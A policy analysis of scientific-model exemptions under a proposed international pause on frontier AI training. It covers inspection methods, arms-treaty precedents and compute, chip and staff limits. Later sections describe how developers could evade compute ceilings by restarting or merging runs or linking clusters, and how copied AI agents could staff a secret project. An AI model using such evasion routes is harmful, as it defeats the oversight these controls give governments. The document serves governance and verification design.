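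Evo 2's training data is also clearly documented. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) reports more than 128,000 genomes in the model's training set. That is too much DNA for anyone to read, but a program could scan it for anything else. Inspectors would have to check the data as well as the code, because Evo 2 splits its input into bytes, the units in which computers store text of any kind, and the same network could learn from English if a developer supplied it.

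The harder question is whether predicting the next letter of DNA, as Evo 2 does, produces general abilities at a large enough scale.

### General abilities from DNA alone

In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) looked for one such ability, in-context learning, which means working out a rule from examples in the prompt with no change to the model's parameters. This ability is a large part of why language models are useful for tasks their developers never planned for.

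The researchers gave the models puzzles unrelated to biology. Each puzzle had a hidden rule that turned one string of eight 0s and 1s into another, for example by flipping every digit or by copying the last digit into every position. There were 100 rules, each made from one or two of 30 basic operations. Each model received between 1 and 128 solved examples, then a new string, and had to give exactly the right answer. The researchers ran eight trials for each combination of rule and number of examples.

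The researchers compared three sizes of Evo 2 with five sizes of Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest Qwen3 took about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, somewhat more than the largest Evo 2. To make the comparison fair, they replaced 0 and 1 with two random DNA letters for Evo 2 and two random digits for Qwen3, and changed the substitutes in every trial.

In both families, each doubling of the number of examples added a roughly constant amount to accuracy. With 128 examples, the versions of Evo 2 with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters both got more than 40% of the answers right, and the largest Qwen3 got nearly 35%. Random guessing would be right one time in 256. The researchers also compared the models with a strategy of always giving the most common answer among the examples. The largest Evo 2 was clearly better than this strategy once it had 16 examples,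 but far worse with only one.

Training on DNA alone gave Evo 2 a modest ability that works outside biology. It got only about 20% of answers right when all eight digits affected the result, and it was worse than Qwen3 at rules that involved counting. The 40-billion-parameter version did hardly better than the 7-billion one despite far more training, so there is little sign that a still larger genome model would be much better at this.

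Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with Qwen3 probably favors Evo 2. Evo 2 was trained entirely on long strings of a few repeated symbols, which were rare in Qwen3's training data. Qwen3's scores rose sharply when real 0s and 1s were used, but its training data had included puzzles like these. The researchers present the result as proof that Evo 2 can learn in context, not that it does so better than a language model.

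The study also shows that a test of general ability can easily mislead. The largest Qwen3 model copied a string unchanged only 12.5% of the time in the unfamiliar format, though Qwen3 models do this easily when the examples are laid out with arrows and line breaks. An inspector who used only the unfamiliar format would have concluded that a capable language model couldn't copy eight symbols. Inspectors would need to test in several formats, including some that suit the model's training data.

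Whether Evo 2's ability matters under MIRI's draft depends on which paragraph of Article VIII applies. Paragraph 1 leaves applied research unrestricted unless it advances general cognitive capabilities "toward ASI levels" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), and Evo 2 is nowhere near that. Paragraph 2, which permits and encourages applied research, omits that phrase, so on a literal reading even a small gain in general ability could count against a project. But a genome model that solves a few more puzzles still can't follow an instruction or operate a computer, so refusing it because of that gain would be hard to justify.

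### Proteins described with keywords

ESM3 looks more like a language model because scientists can prompt it with words. EvolutionaryScale describes prompting it for an enzyme that might break down plastic, using the structure and amino acids of the enzyme's active site and a keyword for a family of protein shapes. The company also writes that ESM3 "reasoned in a chain-of-thought" when it designed a new fluorescent protein. That phrase normally describes chatbots that write out their reasoning.

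But very little language reaches the model. According to the supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025), software turns the keywords for each amino acid into a list of numbers, ignoring word order and giving rarer keywords more weight. It then compresses the list into eight codes, each with 255 possible values. ESM3 receives the keywords only as these codes during training, so it is never given a sentence or the spelling of a word. A small separate network turns ESM3's output codes back into keywords.

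A test that looked for English words in the output would flag ESM3 by mistake, but an inspector who read the conversion code would clear it. The inspector would also have to return later in the run, because Hayes and colleagues switched on an extra input, describing the organism a protein comes from, only for the last 30,000 steps of training the largest model. This change was harmless, but an inspection at the start of the run would have missed it. MIRI's draft has the agency approve a set of small changes in advance and requires developers to report each one they make.

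LOGOS applies a similar approach to more scientific fields. It represents proteins, antibodies, small molecules, chemical reactions and materials in one shared set of tokens, and its developers tested it on six tasks from different fields. An exemption limited to models that handle a single kind of data would exclude LOGOS, with no obvious gain in safety. An inspector should still ask whether its developers trained it from scratch or started from a language model, because the scientific data alone would not show which.

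### Language models retrained for science

C2S-Scale shows why the starting model matters. Researchers at Yale and Google built it by further training Gemma 2, an open Google language model with 27 billion parameters, on data from 57 million human and mouse cells. Google Research's *Teaching machines the language of biology* explains that they turned each cell into a "cell sentence", a list of the names of its most active genes. A scientist can paste in this list and ask in English what type of cell it describes.

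Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* reports that the model generated a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, and that the researchers confirmed its prediction in living cells.

C2S-Scale is a general language model because of Gemma's original training, but an inspector who looked only at the data added since would see almost nothing but biology. Anyone can already download Gemma, so a treaty would gain little by forbidding a version with more training on cells. Giving both models the same general tests would be more useful. If C2S-Scale scored no higher than Gemma, the extra training would not have advanced general AI. It may well score lower, because specialised training can make a model worse at other tasks.

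Inspectors might never see a project like this. The model card, vandijklab's *C2S Scale Gemma 2 27B*, describes a training collection of over 1 billion tokens. One pass through 1 billion tokens would take:

6 × 27 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about a sixtieth of the threshold at which MIRI's draft requires developers to report. The true figure may be much higher, because the card's sample prompt lists 1,000 genes, and 57 million cells described at that length would contain 57 billion gene names. Even at one token per name, a single pass would use about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the threshold, and most gene names probably take more than one token.

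Intern-S1-Pro, which has 1 trillion parameters and uses about 22 billion for each token, is the hardest of the five cases because its developers set out to make it both scientific and general. They found that mixing raw scientific data with ordinary text could confuse the model, so they rewrote much of the science as prose. They turned entries from databases such as PubChem, a public collection of chemical compounds, into grammatical sentences. Where an answer was a bare number, they had another model write out the reasoning that led to it. An inspector who read a sample of this data might find only chemistry, but practice reasoning about chemistry in English could also improve the model's reasoning about other subjects.

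The scores in *Intern-S1-Pro* show both sides of the model. GPT-5.2 was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning (SciReasoner) | 55.5 | 13.6 |
| DNA, RNA and protein sequences (Biology-Instruction) | 52.5 | 10.2 |
| Broad knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 93.1 | 100.0 |
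| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 74.3 | 87.7 |
| Research on the web (GAIA) | 77.4 | 71.1 |

Intern-S1-Pro looks like a frontier model of early 2026, or close to one, on the last four tests. An inspector who ran only scientific tests would miss this, because on the first two it looks like a specialised scientific model far ahead of a general one.

The training used enough computation for the classification to matter. The developers continued training on 6 trillion tokens, which by the parameter rule took about 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting reinforcement learning. That is below MIRI's cap on new models, but they started from an earlier model, Intern-S1, which had already learned from more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data, according to *Intern-S1* (2025). If the earlier model predated the treaty, the new training would count as post-training and use about eight times the computation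 allowed for it. The developers would then need an exemption, and they could honestly describe their work as scientific.

Intern-S1-Pro's developers also have a scientific argument for keeping the model general. They compared it with a specialised biology model on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. Both had learned from the same underlying dataset, and Intern-S1-Pro did better on 17 of the tasks and averaged 52.5 against 39.2. This doesn't prove that general text made the difference, because Intern-S1-Pro is also larger and its developers had improved the way the data was presented. But if the result holds up, a ban on text in exempt models would make them worse at biology. More testing could measure how much worse, but negotiators would have to settle in the treaty whether that loss is acceptable, because inspectors could not decide it.

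### What inspectors could examine under MIRI's draft

For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft would let inspectors apply all four tests. The code and data that developers must supply in advance would show what the model learns from, what it can output and what it learns to predict. The draft doesn't specifically require developers to supply the starting model, but the agency may ask for any further documentation. It may also ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the model) during training and for the finished model, so inspectors could test general abilities as they develop.

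If those tests reveal worrying abilities, the agency can order a pause. The order can cover a whole class of training runs, so an alarming result from one genome model could stop work on all genome models.

Inspectors would also need to confirm that the developer used the declared code and data. Article VII would require operators to declare what their chips are doing and would let inspectors rerun declared work to check. Scher and colleagues do not specify a method. Inspectors could start from a checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two would rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, so inspectors would have to allow for small differences. Repeating 1% of Evo 2's run would take about eight hours on 2,048 H100s at 40% utilisation. The laboratory would have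 to keep its checkpoints and a record of which data it used at each step.

Commercial secrecy and patient privacy would make these inspections harder, even with the supervised and logged access to data that Scher and colleagues propose. The agency can refuse a run if it doesn't get enough access, so a drug company might have to choose between showing its unpublished compounds and giving up the project. Handing over checkpoints could be worse for the company, because the finished model may be its most valuable asset. Models can also memorise parts of their training data, so a checkpoint trained on patients' records could reveal information about those patients.

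For facilities that matter to national security, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. A military laboratory that trained biological models might qualify, even though other governments would especially want to inspect it.

Automated checks would solve much of the privacy problem for DNA. A program running inside the laboratory could confirm that a dataset contained only genetic sequences without showing any patient's genome to an inspector. Doctors' notes are harder to check, because a simple program can't tell whether a passage of English is medical or general, so a person would have to read samples. Privacy would therefore limit inspection most for models trained on text, the ones inspectors most need to examine. An AI model inside the laboratory could read the notes and report only a summary, but both the laboratory and the inspectors would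 have to trust it.

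## How have earlier arms treaties limited permitted activities that preserve forbidden skills?

Earlier arms treaties mostly restricted how people could use their skills, rather than the skills themselves. Several permitted peaceful activities, such as building airliners or using nuclear explosives to dig canals, that required much the same expertise as forbidden ones. Numerical limits that outsiders could check held best. The worst failure came under a treaty that permitted work according to its purpose and had no inspections.

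### German airliners after the First World War

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned a German air force but not German airlines. It also banned making or importing aircraft for six months. In *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934*, Vocke (1981) describes how the Allies applied that ban to civil aircraft too, and claimed every aircraft built for the German military, including those that airlines had since bought. A control commission with about 350 staff enforced these rules. It let airlines and other users keep 145 former warplanes if they paid for them a second time.

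The commission feared that a large civil fleet could become a secret air force. One airline aroused suspicion because it had 62 aircraft for only a few routes. Vocke explains that the airline needed spares because its ageing aircraft often broke down. The fleet was a real business, but it was also a military reserve. The army, which had no aircraft of its own, used airliners for courier and observation flights and regularly received lists of where they were.

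Allied officials also worried about the people. At a 1919 meeting recorded in the U.S. Department of State's *Paris Peace Conf. 180.03501/52*, one speaker warned that Germany was heavily subsidising civil aviation and that the industry employed Germany's best military brains. The aircraft maker Junkers had kept its designers together. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Professor Junkers told them on the morning of the armistice to stop military work and design a civil transport. Their all-metal aircraft, the F 13, flew three days before Germany signed the treaty.

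Germany could not resume aircraft production until May 1922, and then only under rules that separated civil from military aircraft by performance. *German Air Traffic*, a newspaper report from that July held by Papers Past, gives the limits as an altitude of 4,000 metres, a speed of 170 kilometres an hour and a load of 600 kilograms. Other rules limited fuel and prohibited aircraft that could fly without a pilot. The best German fighters of 1918 had reached about 190 kilometres an hour, so a new fighter within the limits would have been slower than the old ones. The Evening Post's *German Aircraft* (1922) reports that any aircraft over the limits counted as military and had to be destroyed, and that the terms also provided for control of factories and their technical staff.

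German manufacturers objected that there was no sharp line between civil and military aircraft. In another report in Papers Past, their association's director complained that the rules would prevent experiments needed to make flying safer.

The commission could be ruthless inside Germany. Vocke describes a Bavarian company that rebuilt a twin-engined warplane as an eight-seat airliner during the building ban, hoping to persuade the inspectors to accept it afterwards. The inspectors saw its test flight, destroyed the plane and closed the company. But they had no such power abroad. Dornier built flying boats in Italy, Junkers opened a factory near Moscow, and from 1925 the German army secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union.

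Reichstagsprotokolle's *Luftfahrwesen*, an index to the German parliament's records, shows that the performance limits ended in 1926 after an agreement in Paris. Vocke judges that the restrictions had held back technical development until then. But they did not break up the design teams. Germany announced a new air force in 1935, and a year later a Junkers airliner, the Ju 52, was serving as a bomber in Spain.

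### Battleships converted into aircraft carriers

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap many of their largest warships and build almost no new ones. To save money, Article IX (*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, 1922) let each country convert two ships that it would otherwise have to scrap, finished or unfinished, into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Other carriers could not exceed 27,000 tons.

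The converted ships counted towards a national limit on total carrier tonnage, which was 135,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 81,000 tons for Japan. Two conversions of the maximum size would have used four-fifths of Japan's limit. Each converted ship could carry at most eight guns above 6 inches in calibre and none above 8 inches, while battleships could have 16-inch guns. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, says the gun limit was meant to stop a country from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

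Even a limit in tons needed a long definition, because a ship's weight depends on how much fuel, water and ammunition it carries. The United States later used a separate allowance for protection against air and submarine attack to take its two conversions above 33,000 tons.

Those two ships were the Lexington and the Saratoga, and Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga. The U.S. Navy describes these conversions as a perhaps unintended effect of the treaty, which encouraged countries to convert hulls rather than scrap them. The work gave shipyards experience with large carriers, and both navies then had years of practice using the ships. The negotiators had regarded carriers as minor and unproven, and classed all those existing in 1921 as "experimental". By 1941, when the Akagi and the Kaga took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor, carriers were replacing battleships as the most important warships.

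The powers adjusted the rules as they learned. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, banned landing decks on existing battleships and limited the guns on small carriers. Neither the London treaty nor the Washington treaty survived the 1930s, because Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

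### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to create underground storage, put out burning gas wells and map the Earth's crust. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) counts 122 of them between 1965 and 1988. A smaller American programme, Plowshare, tried to dig craters and release natural gas.

Weapons designers did much of the work on peaceful nuclear explosions. One of the Soviet Union's chief weapons designers headed its programme, and two weapons laboratories supplied the explosives, some of them specially designed. The American programme, Plowshare, carried out 12 field experiments and funded another 16 tests to develop nuclear devices, so it gave American designers more practice in making nuclear explosives than in using them for engineering.

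In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A higher limit for peaceful explosions would have offered a way around that limit. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* says there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a nuclear weapon and that of a peaceful nuclear explosive. The department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, a 1976 briefing for American allies, says the negotiators looked hard for a way to allow larger peaceful explosions without military benefit but found none.

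The *PNE Treaty* (1976) therefore applied the same limit of 150 kilotons to each peaceful explosion. A country could set off several within seconds of each other, as it might to dig a canal, up to a total of 1,500 kilotons. An agreed statement excluded the testing of new devices from peaceful use, so designers could do that only at weapons test sites, under the rules for weapons. The other side's rights grew with the planned total:

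| Planned total yield | Rights of the other side |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 kilotons | Advance data on purpose, place, date, yield and rock, but no observers |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Observers, if both sides agreed they were needed |
| 150 to 500 kilotons (groups only) | Observers, who could measure each explosion |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons (groups only) | The same, plus a local network of seismometers to detect any hidden extra explosion |

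These rights were a breakthrough, because the Soviet Union had never before accepted observers on its territory. But the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, with a new protocol that required notice of any explosion above 35 kilotons. By then both programmes had ended, so no observer watched a peaceful explosion under the treaty. The yield limit had not been demanding either, since the largest Soviet peaceful explosion was 140 kilotons and most were between 2 and 20.

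An explosion's purpose was harder to establish than its size. Three Soviet explosions near the Caspian Sea in 1969 and 1970 were officially experiments in making reservoirs, but nobody is known to have used the craters for water. Russian newspapers later reported that the real aim was to find a site for testing much larger weapons. Nordyke calls these reports unconfirmed but finds them consistent with the history of Soviet testing.

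Negotiators considered peaceful nuclear explosions again in the 1990s, while drafting a ban on all nuclear tests. China wanted an exemption for them. Iran proposed allowing one if four-fifths of the member states approved and inspectors confirmed its purpose, and Russia suggested a moratorium until any military benefit could be ruled out. *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that several opponents of peaceful explosions at first liked these ideas because they assumed that no explosion would ever meet the conditions.

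Campaigners then pointed out that a laboratory could hire a design team just to work on meeting the conditions. They warned that the exemption could be "a life-saver for the nuclear weapon laboratories" even if nobody ever used it. Delegates also remembered that India had described its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, as peaceful. By the end of March 1996 most delegations opposed the exemption.

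The final text of the test ban prohibits peaceful nuclear explosions along with all others. A review conference can reconsider the question, but permitting them would require consensus there and again at an amendment conference. UNIDIR considers this so unlikely that no laboratory could use it to justify a research programme. In its analysis of *Article VIII*, which contains the procedure, the US government concludes that it knows of no way to prevent military benefits from such explosions. The test ban has still not entered into force.

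Of these cases, the test-ban talks came closest to the question of whether a scientific exemption would sustain frontier training teams. The delegates decided that keeping weapons designers employed was harmful in itself, regardless of what happened with the peaceful nuclear explosions. The decision was easier than it would be for AI, because hardly any country except China still wanted the explosions. Both superpowers had given them up amid environmental concerns and doubts about their economic value.

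### Small amounts of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows countries to make small amounts of even the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection. An army, for example, needs nerve agent to test its gas masks and detectors. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limits each country to one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time. By comparison, Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined.

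A country must make most of the tonne it is allowed at a single small facility. No reaction vessel at that facility may hold more than 100 litres, the larger vessels may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and others may make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research or medicine. Inspectors visit all these facilities and can install monitoring instruments. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare their production.

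Chemists at these facilities keep the skill of making nerve agents, and the convention isn't designed to prevent that. Because the vessels are small and continuous operation is banned, they get no practice in mass production. A country that wanted an arsenal would still have to build a large plant and learn to run it.

The best-known breaches took place outside this system. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW, the organisation that enforces the convention, blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in 2017, four years after Syria joined the convention and declared its stocks. Britain blamed Russia for a poisoning in Salisbury in 2018 with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the convention did not yet list. Member states agreed to add Novichoks the following year, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes that this was the first change to the lists since the convention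 took effect. Novichoks were already illegal as weapons, because the convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical meant for use as one, but the strictest limits and declaration requirements did not apply to them until the change took effect in June 2020.

### Biological research without limits or inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A country may grow anthrax to develop a vaccine, but the treaty doesn't specify how much is justified, and it has no inspectors.

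The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes an organisation founded in 1973, officially as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. It had about 40 research and production sites, and its staff split their work roughly equally between new weapons and cures. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and plants in the wider programme, some under the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture, plus five military sites.

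Biopreparat's cover worked because much of its civilian work was real. A visitor would have met scientists developing vaccines with the equipment that work requires. Secrecy inside the organisation kept even its managers from knowing about high-level decisions on weapons. According to Chas (2022), the full extent of the programme emerged only after defections. The first important defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, 16 years after Biopreparat was founded.

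Besides preserving skills, the peaceful exemption provided jobs, buildings and an explanation for the Soviet biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

### Which kinds of limit held

Limits on quantity worked best when the quantity was hard to hide and did not depend on anyone's intentions. Seismologists in another country can estimate the size of an explosion, and a photograph shows how many large guns a ship carries. But countries often kept to these limits because they had little reason to break them. The Soviet Union did not need peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons, and Japan left the naval treaties when it wanted a larger fleet.

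Restricting an activity to specific sites makes inspection easier, since a small team can watch one chemical facility but not a whole industry. Any production elsewhere is then evidence of a breach, whatever its purpose. But the restriction works only where inspectors can go, so German designers could continue their work in Italy and the Soviet Union.

Limits based only on an activity's purpose were the weakest. Biopreparat, the Caspian explosions and the German airlines all had plausible civilian purposes, and in two of the three cases the purpose was at least partly genuine. Proving that civilian work was real therefore did not rule out military work alongside it. Purpose limits worked better when combined with numerical limits, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where inspectors at the smaller facilities check that the amounts of chemicals fit the declared use.

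The effectiveness of observation is harder to judge because the most elaborate scheme, which covered nuclear explosions, was never used. The commission in Germany found forbidden aircraft, but it worked in a defeated country that could not refuse it entry. The United States and China would admit each other's inspectors by choice.

At most, these treaties restricted the scale at which skilled people could practise, as with the chemists' small vessels, or slowed their progress, as with German aircraft designers before 1926. None of the treaties stopped them from practising altogether or made them forget what they knew.

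### Where the comparison with training computation fails

A treaty on AI would have one advantage over the treaty on peaceful explosions, because a genome model can't do the work of a general-purpose chatbot, whereas a nuclear explosive made for digging a canal can also destroy a city. Inspectors can tell the two models apart by their training data, at least if they see all of it. But the same chips and engineers can be used to train either kind of model, so the nuclear comparison fits them much better than it fits the finished models.

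The most serious difference is that software can be copied. The one-tonne limit on chemical agents works because anyone who wants a second tonne has to make it, with more raw materials and plant time. A cap on FLOP restricts only the training of a forbidden model, and a developer who has trained one can make a thousand copies without any further training. Inspectors also couldn't do what the commission in Germany did with the converted warplane, because they could never be sure they had destroyed every copy.

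Biology comes closest to this, because a small sample of microbes can multiply to fill a large fermenter within days. That is one reason a fixed limit in grams would have added little to the Biological Weapons Convention. AI is easier to control in one respect, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, while a fermenter is ordinary industrial equipment.

Software also improves while the limit stays the same. An explosion of 150 kilotons was as powerful in 1990, when the treaty on peaceful explosions took effect, as in 1976, when the two countries signed it. Suppose instead that the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite for language models. Over 14 years it would fall by a factor of:

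3^14 ≈ 4.8 million

Nobody knows whether progress would continue at that rate for so long, and it would probably slow during a pause that also restricted research. The older treaties had a milder version of this problem. As aircraft improved, carriers became more dangerous within the same tonnage, and chemists developed agents that were not on the lists. The parties had years to respond, but the 23 years it took to update the chemical lists would be far too long for AI.

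Finally, the older treaties dealt with skills that only people had. Biopreparat needed thousands of scientists, and two of them defected and described what they had seen. AI agents already do some of the work of training large models, and a government could copy them to a secret data centre without moving any engineers. With agents doing part of the work, the project would need to recruit fewer people, so there would be fewer for inspectors to interview and fewer who might reveal it.

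## How could treaty drafters limit the exemption?

Drafters first have to decide how many practised teams they want to keep during the pause. Drafters who mainly fear a breach want as few as possible, while those who expect a supervised restart want some. The decision affects which limits they choose as well as how strict they make them, because most limits on an exemption restrict chips much more than people.

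### Choosing an aim

The best argument for allowing few teams is that mistakenly dispersing them would do less harm than mistakenly keeping them. If the parties disperse their engineers and later agree to restart frontier training, they may lose several months to rehiring and rebuilding. That is a small loss after a pause of years, and an agreed restart has no deadline. If they keep the teams and one party breaks the agreement, that party skips those months of rebuilding, and other governments have that much less time to respond. Finke recommends letting a country withdraw with four months' notice, so another four months of rehiring would double the warning.

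Practised engineers also matter more if a treaty leaves AI chips in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft treaty keeps the chips because they are valuable for running existing models, which removes most of that delay. A shortage of practised engineers is one of the few things left that would slow a country down.

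The best argument for keeping some teams is that engineers who lose their jobs keep their skills, and some would take them where inspectors couldn't see them. Governments faced this problem after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for AI engineers whom their treaty might put out of work. A known team in an inspected building is easier to watch than 150 people spread across small companies and military laboratories. An honest country would also have a workforce ready if large-scale training restarted or another country cheated.

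Despite their different aims, both drafters want to know where the engineers are, and neither wants a team to have access to a huge cluster. A limit on connected chips, a register of staff and on-site inspectors would suit both. They would disagree mainly about how much exempt training to allow each year.

### Limits on the models

A list of permitted fields, such as protein structure or weather, would stop a company from openly using the exemption for a chatbot. It would also hurt scientists whose fields the drafters forgot or whose models cover several fields. The list could fail the way the biological weapons treaty did, because both depend on purpose. A developer could register a general language model under "medicine". Drafters could reduce that risk by listing permitted kinds of data instead of fields, and by excluding any model built from one trained on ordinary text.

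If a treaty listed the exempt models, someone would have to update the list. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI laws include a purpose clause, which states what the law is for and limits later changes to its scope. In a treaty, such a clause could let officials add earthquake models to the list but forbid them to add any model that follows written instructions.

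A ceiling on the compute used in each training run limits how capable an exempt model can become, and restricts only the scientific projects that need more. A developer could evade it by stopping at the ceiling and starting a nominally new run from the saved model, or by training several models and merging them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, suggests counting merged models' shared training once and adding the compute each branch used afterwards. For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, however, it would count only the largest component, which it acknowledges could let a developer hide compute. A treaty would be safer if it applied the ceiling to the combined compute of every run whose parameters the final model inherits.

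Allowing only approved methods, as MIRI's draft does, would delay scientists with unusual designs. It would keep a team from using a scientific budget to develop better ways to train general AI, but the team could still practise the existing ones. That is acceptable to a drafter planning for general AI training to resume, since the team's methods would then be no older than anyone else's.

### Limits on the chips

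A yearly allowance of computation for each country's exempt training would limit how many chips that training could use. Governments would have to divide the allowance among developers, and a university might lose its share to a large company. A government that wanted to keep a large-scale training team ready could also use up its allowance on runs of little scientific value. Companies might move projects to countries with unused allowances, unless the treaty also counted those projects against the allowance of the developer's home country. Anthropic has proposed that frontier companies publish how they allocate their computation. Those figures would help inspectors check how much of the allowance companies use, but not how much public laboratories use.

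Neither of these FLOP limits restricts how fast a model can be trained. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could use 2 × 10^25 FLOP in about six days and be free for other work for the rest of the year. A ceiling on connected chips would slow a forbidden run and keep engineers from practising on very large clusters. With a ceiling of 4,096 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost two years at 40% utilisation, compared with 29 days on 100,000. A scientific run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would take about five weeks, which few scientists would mind.

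An owner could get around this ceiling by connecting several permitted clusters. To prevent this, drafters could borrow the definition in MIRI's draft, which treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job. An exempt cluster would then need its own site, so scientists could no longer rent part of a large commercial data centre, as Evo 2's developers did.

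Withdrawal rules matter too. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its monitored clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. That would include its scientific clusters, leaving its experienced team with nothing to train models on. Finke's four-month version has no such requirement, so a treaty that adopted it would depend more on keeping exempt clusters small.

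### Limits on the people

A register of everyone who works on exempt runs would make a secret project harder to staff, although it would not reduce the workers' skills. If 30 engineers suddenly left a genome laboratory for an unnamed employer, other governments would have some warning. The register could be fairly short. Scher and colleagues added up 2,708 listed contributors to six leading AI models and estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers in all. Scientists would lose some privacy, and some might avoid exempt projects for fear of restrictions on their later careers. The register would also miss people who had learned the work elsewhere and AI agents that could do part of it.

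Drafters could also require American and Chinese engineers to work together on the same projects. Each government would have witnesses inside the other's most experienced teams, and neither could assign such a team to forbidden work without first removing its foreign members. The engineers would remain available if the two countries jointly restarted large-scale training. But the country with better methods would teach them to its rival, and the scientists would face visa problems and security checks. A government could also keep a second team at home with no foreign members.

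Requiring projects to publish their results would help outsiders notice one that used a great deal of computation and produced no science. Drug companies would object, and some biology results are dangerous to publish. Publication could also shorten everyone's breakout time if the results included better training methods. A reasonable compromise would be for projects to publish their scientific findings and total computation but give their code only to the treaty's agency.

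### Approval and expiry

Treaty drafters could let each major power veto an exemption, which would give rivals a direct check on each other's programmes. Scientists would wait longer for approval and be less certain of getting it. The veto can fail if governments quarrel and block everything, or if they are friendly enough to approve each other's doubtful projects.

Drafters could set different exemption procedures for different projects. Weil and colleagues list five ways these procedures can differ: the evidence required, who decides, how long the exemption lasts, whether the criteria are fixed or flexible, and whether approval is automatic. A weather model trained from scratch on measurements could get automatic approval once inspectors confirmed its data and size. A model that had learned from any text could require a full scientific case and a vote.

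An expiry date on each exemption, perhaps two years after approval, would make it harder for a temporary project to become a permanent cluster, and harder for laboratories to recruit staff and sign long leases. Renewal could become routine, because the laboratory and its government would both press for it.

Finke warns that developers who are confident a time limit will not be renewed could spend the end of the pause preparing to expand. An exempt team would be well placed to do that. Drafters could reduce the yearly total in the final year of a fixed-term pause, unless the parties had already agreed on a supervised restart.

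### A worked example

A treaty could keep MIRI's general cap of 10^24 FLOP but allow scientific runs of up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, and limit all runs above the general cap to a combined 2 × 10^25 FLOP per country per year. The per-run limit would be 2.2 times Evo 2's training computation, so every published scientific model would fit under it. If the record training computation for biology models resumed its recent growth of about 1.5 times a year from now, it would reach that limit around the end of 2028.

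The yearly total would allow four runs at the ceiling, or about nine the size of Evo 2:

2 × 10^25 ÷ (2.25 × 10^24) ≈ 8.9

The number of H100s that these runs would occupy all year at 40% utilisation is:

2 × 10^25 ÷ (990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds) ≈ 1,600

That is under 2% of a 100,000-chip cluster. At 14% utilisation, the lowest estimate for Evo 2, it would be about 4,600 chips.

The clause limits staff much less tightly. At 15 engineers per project, nine separate projects would employ 135 people in each country, which is close to David Luan's count of people fit to lead a very expensive training run. If one team did all nine runs in turn, each country would employ only 15. A drafter who wants to limit the number of engineers ready for large training runs therefore has to limit staff directly.

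Only the yearly total changes in the next table. The last column shows how long the chips that exempt training keeps in use would take to complete a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly total per country | Runs the size of Evo 2 | H100s busy all year | Engineers, at 15 per run | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 400 | 30 | 20 years |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 | 1,600 | 135 | 5 years |
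| 10^26 FLOP | 44 | 8,000 | 660 | 1 year |

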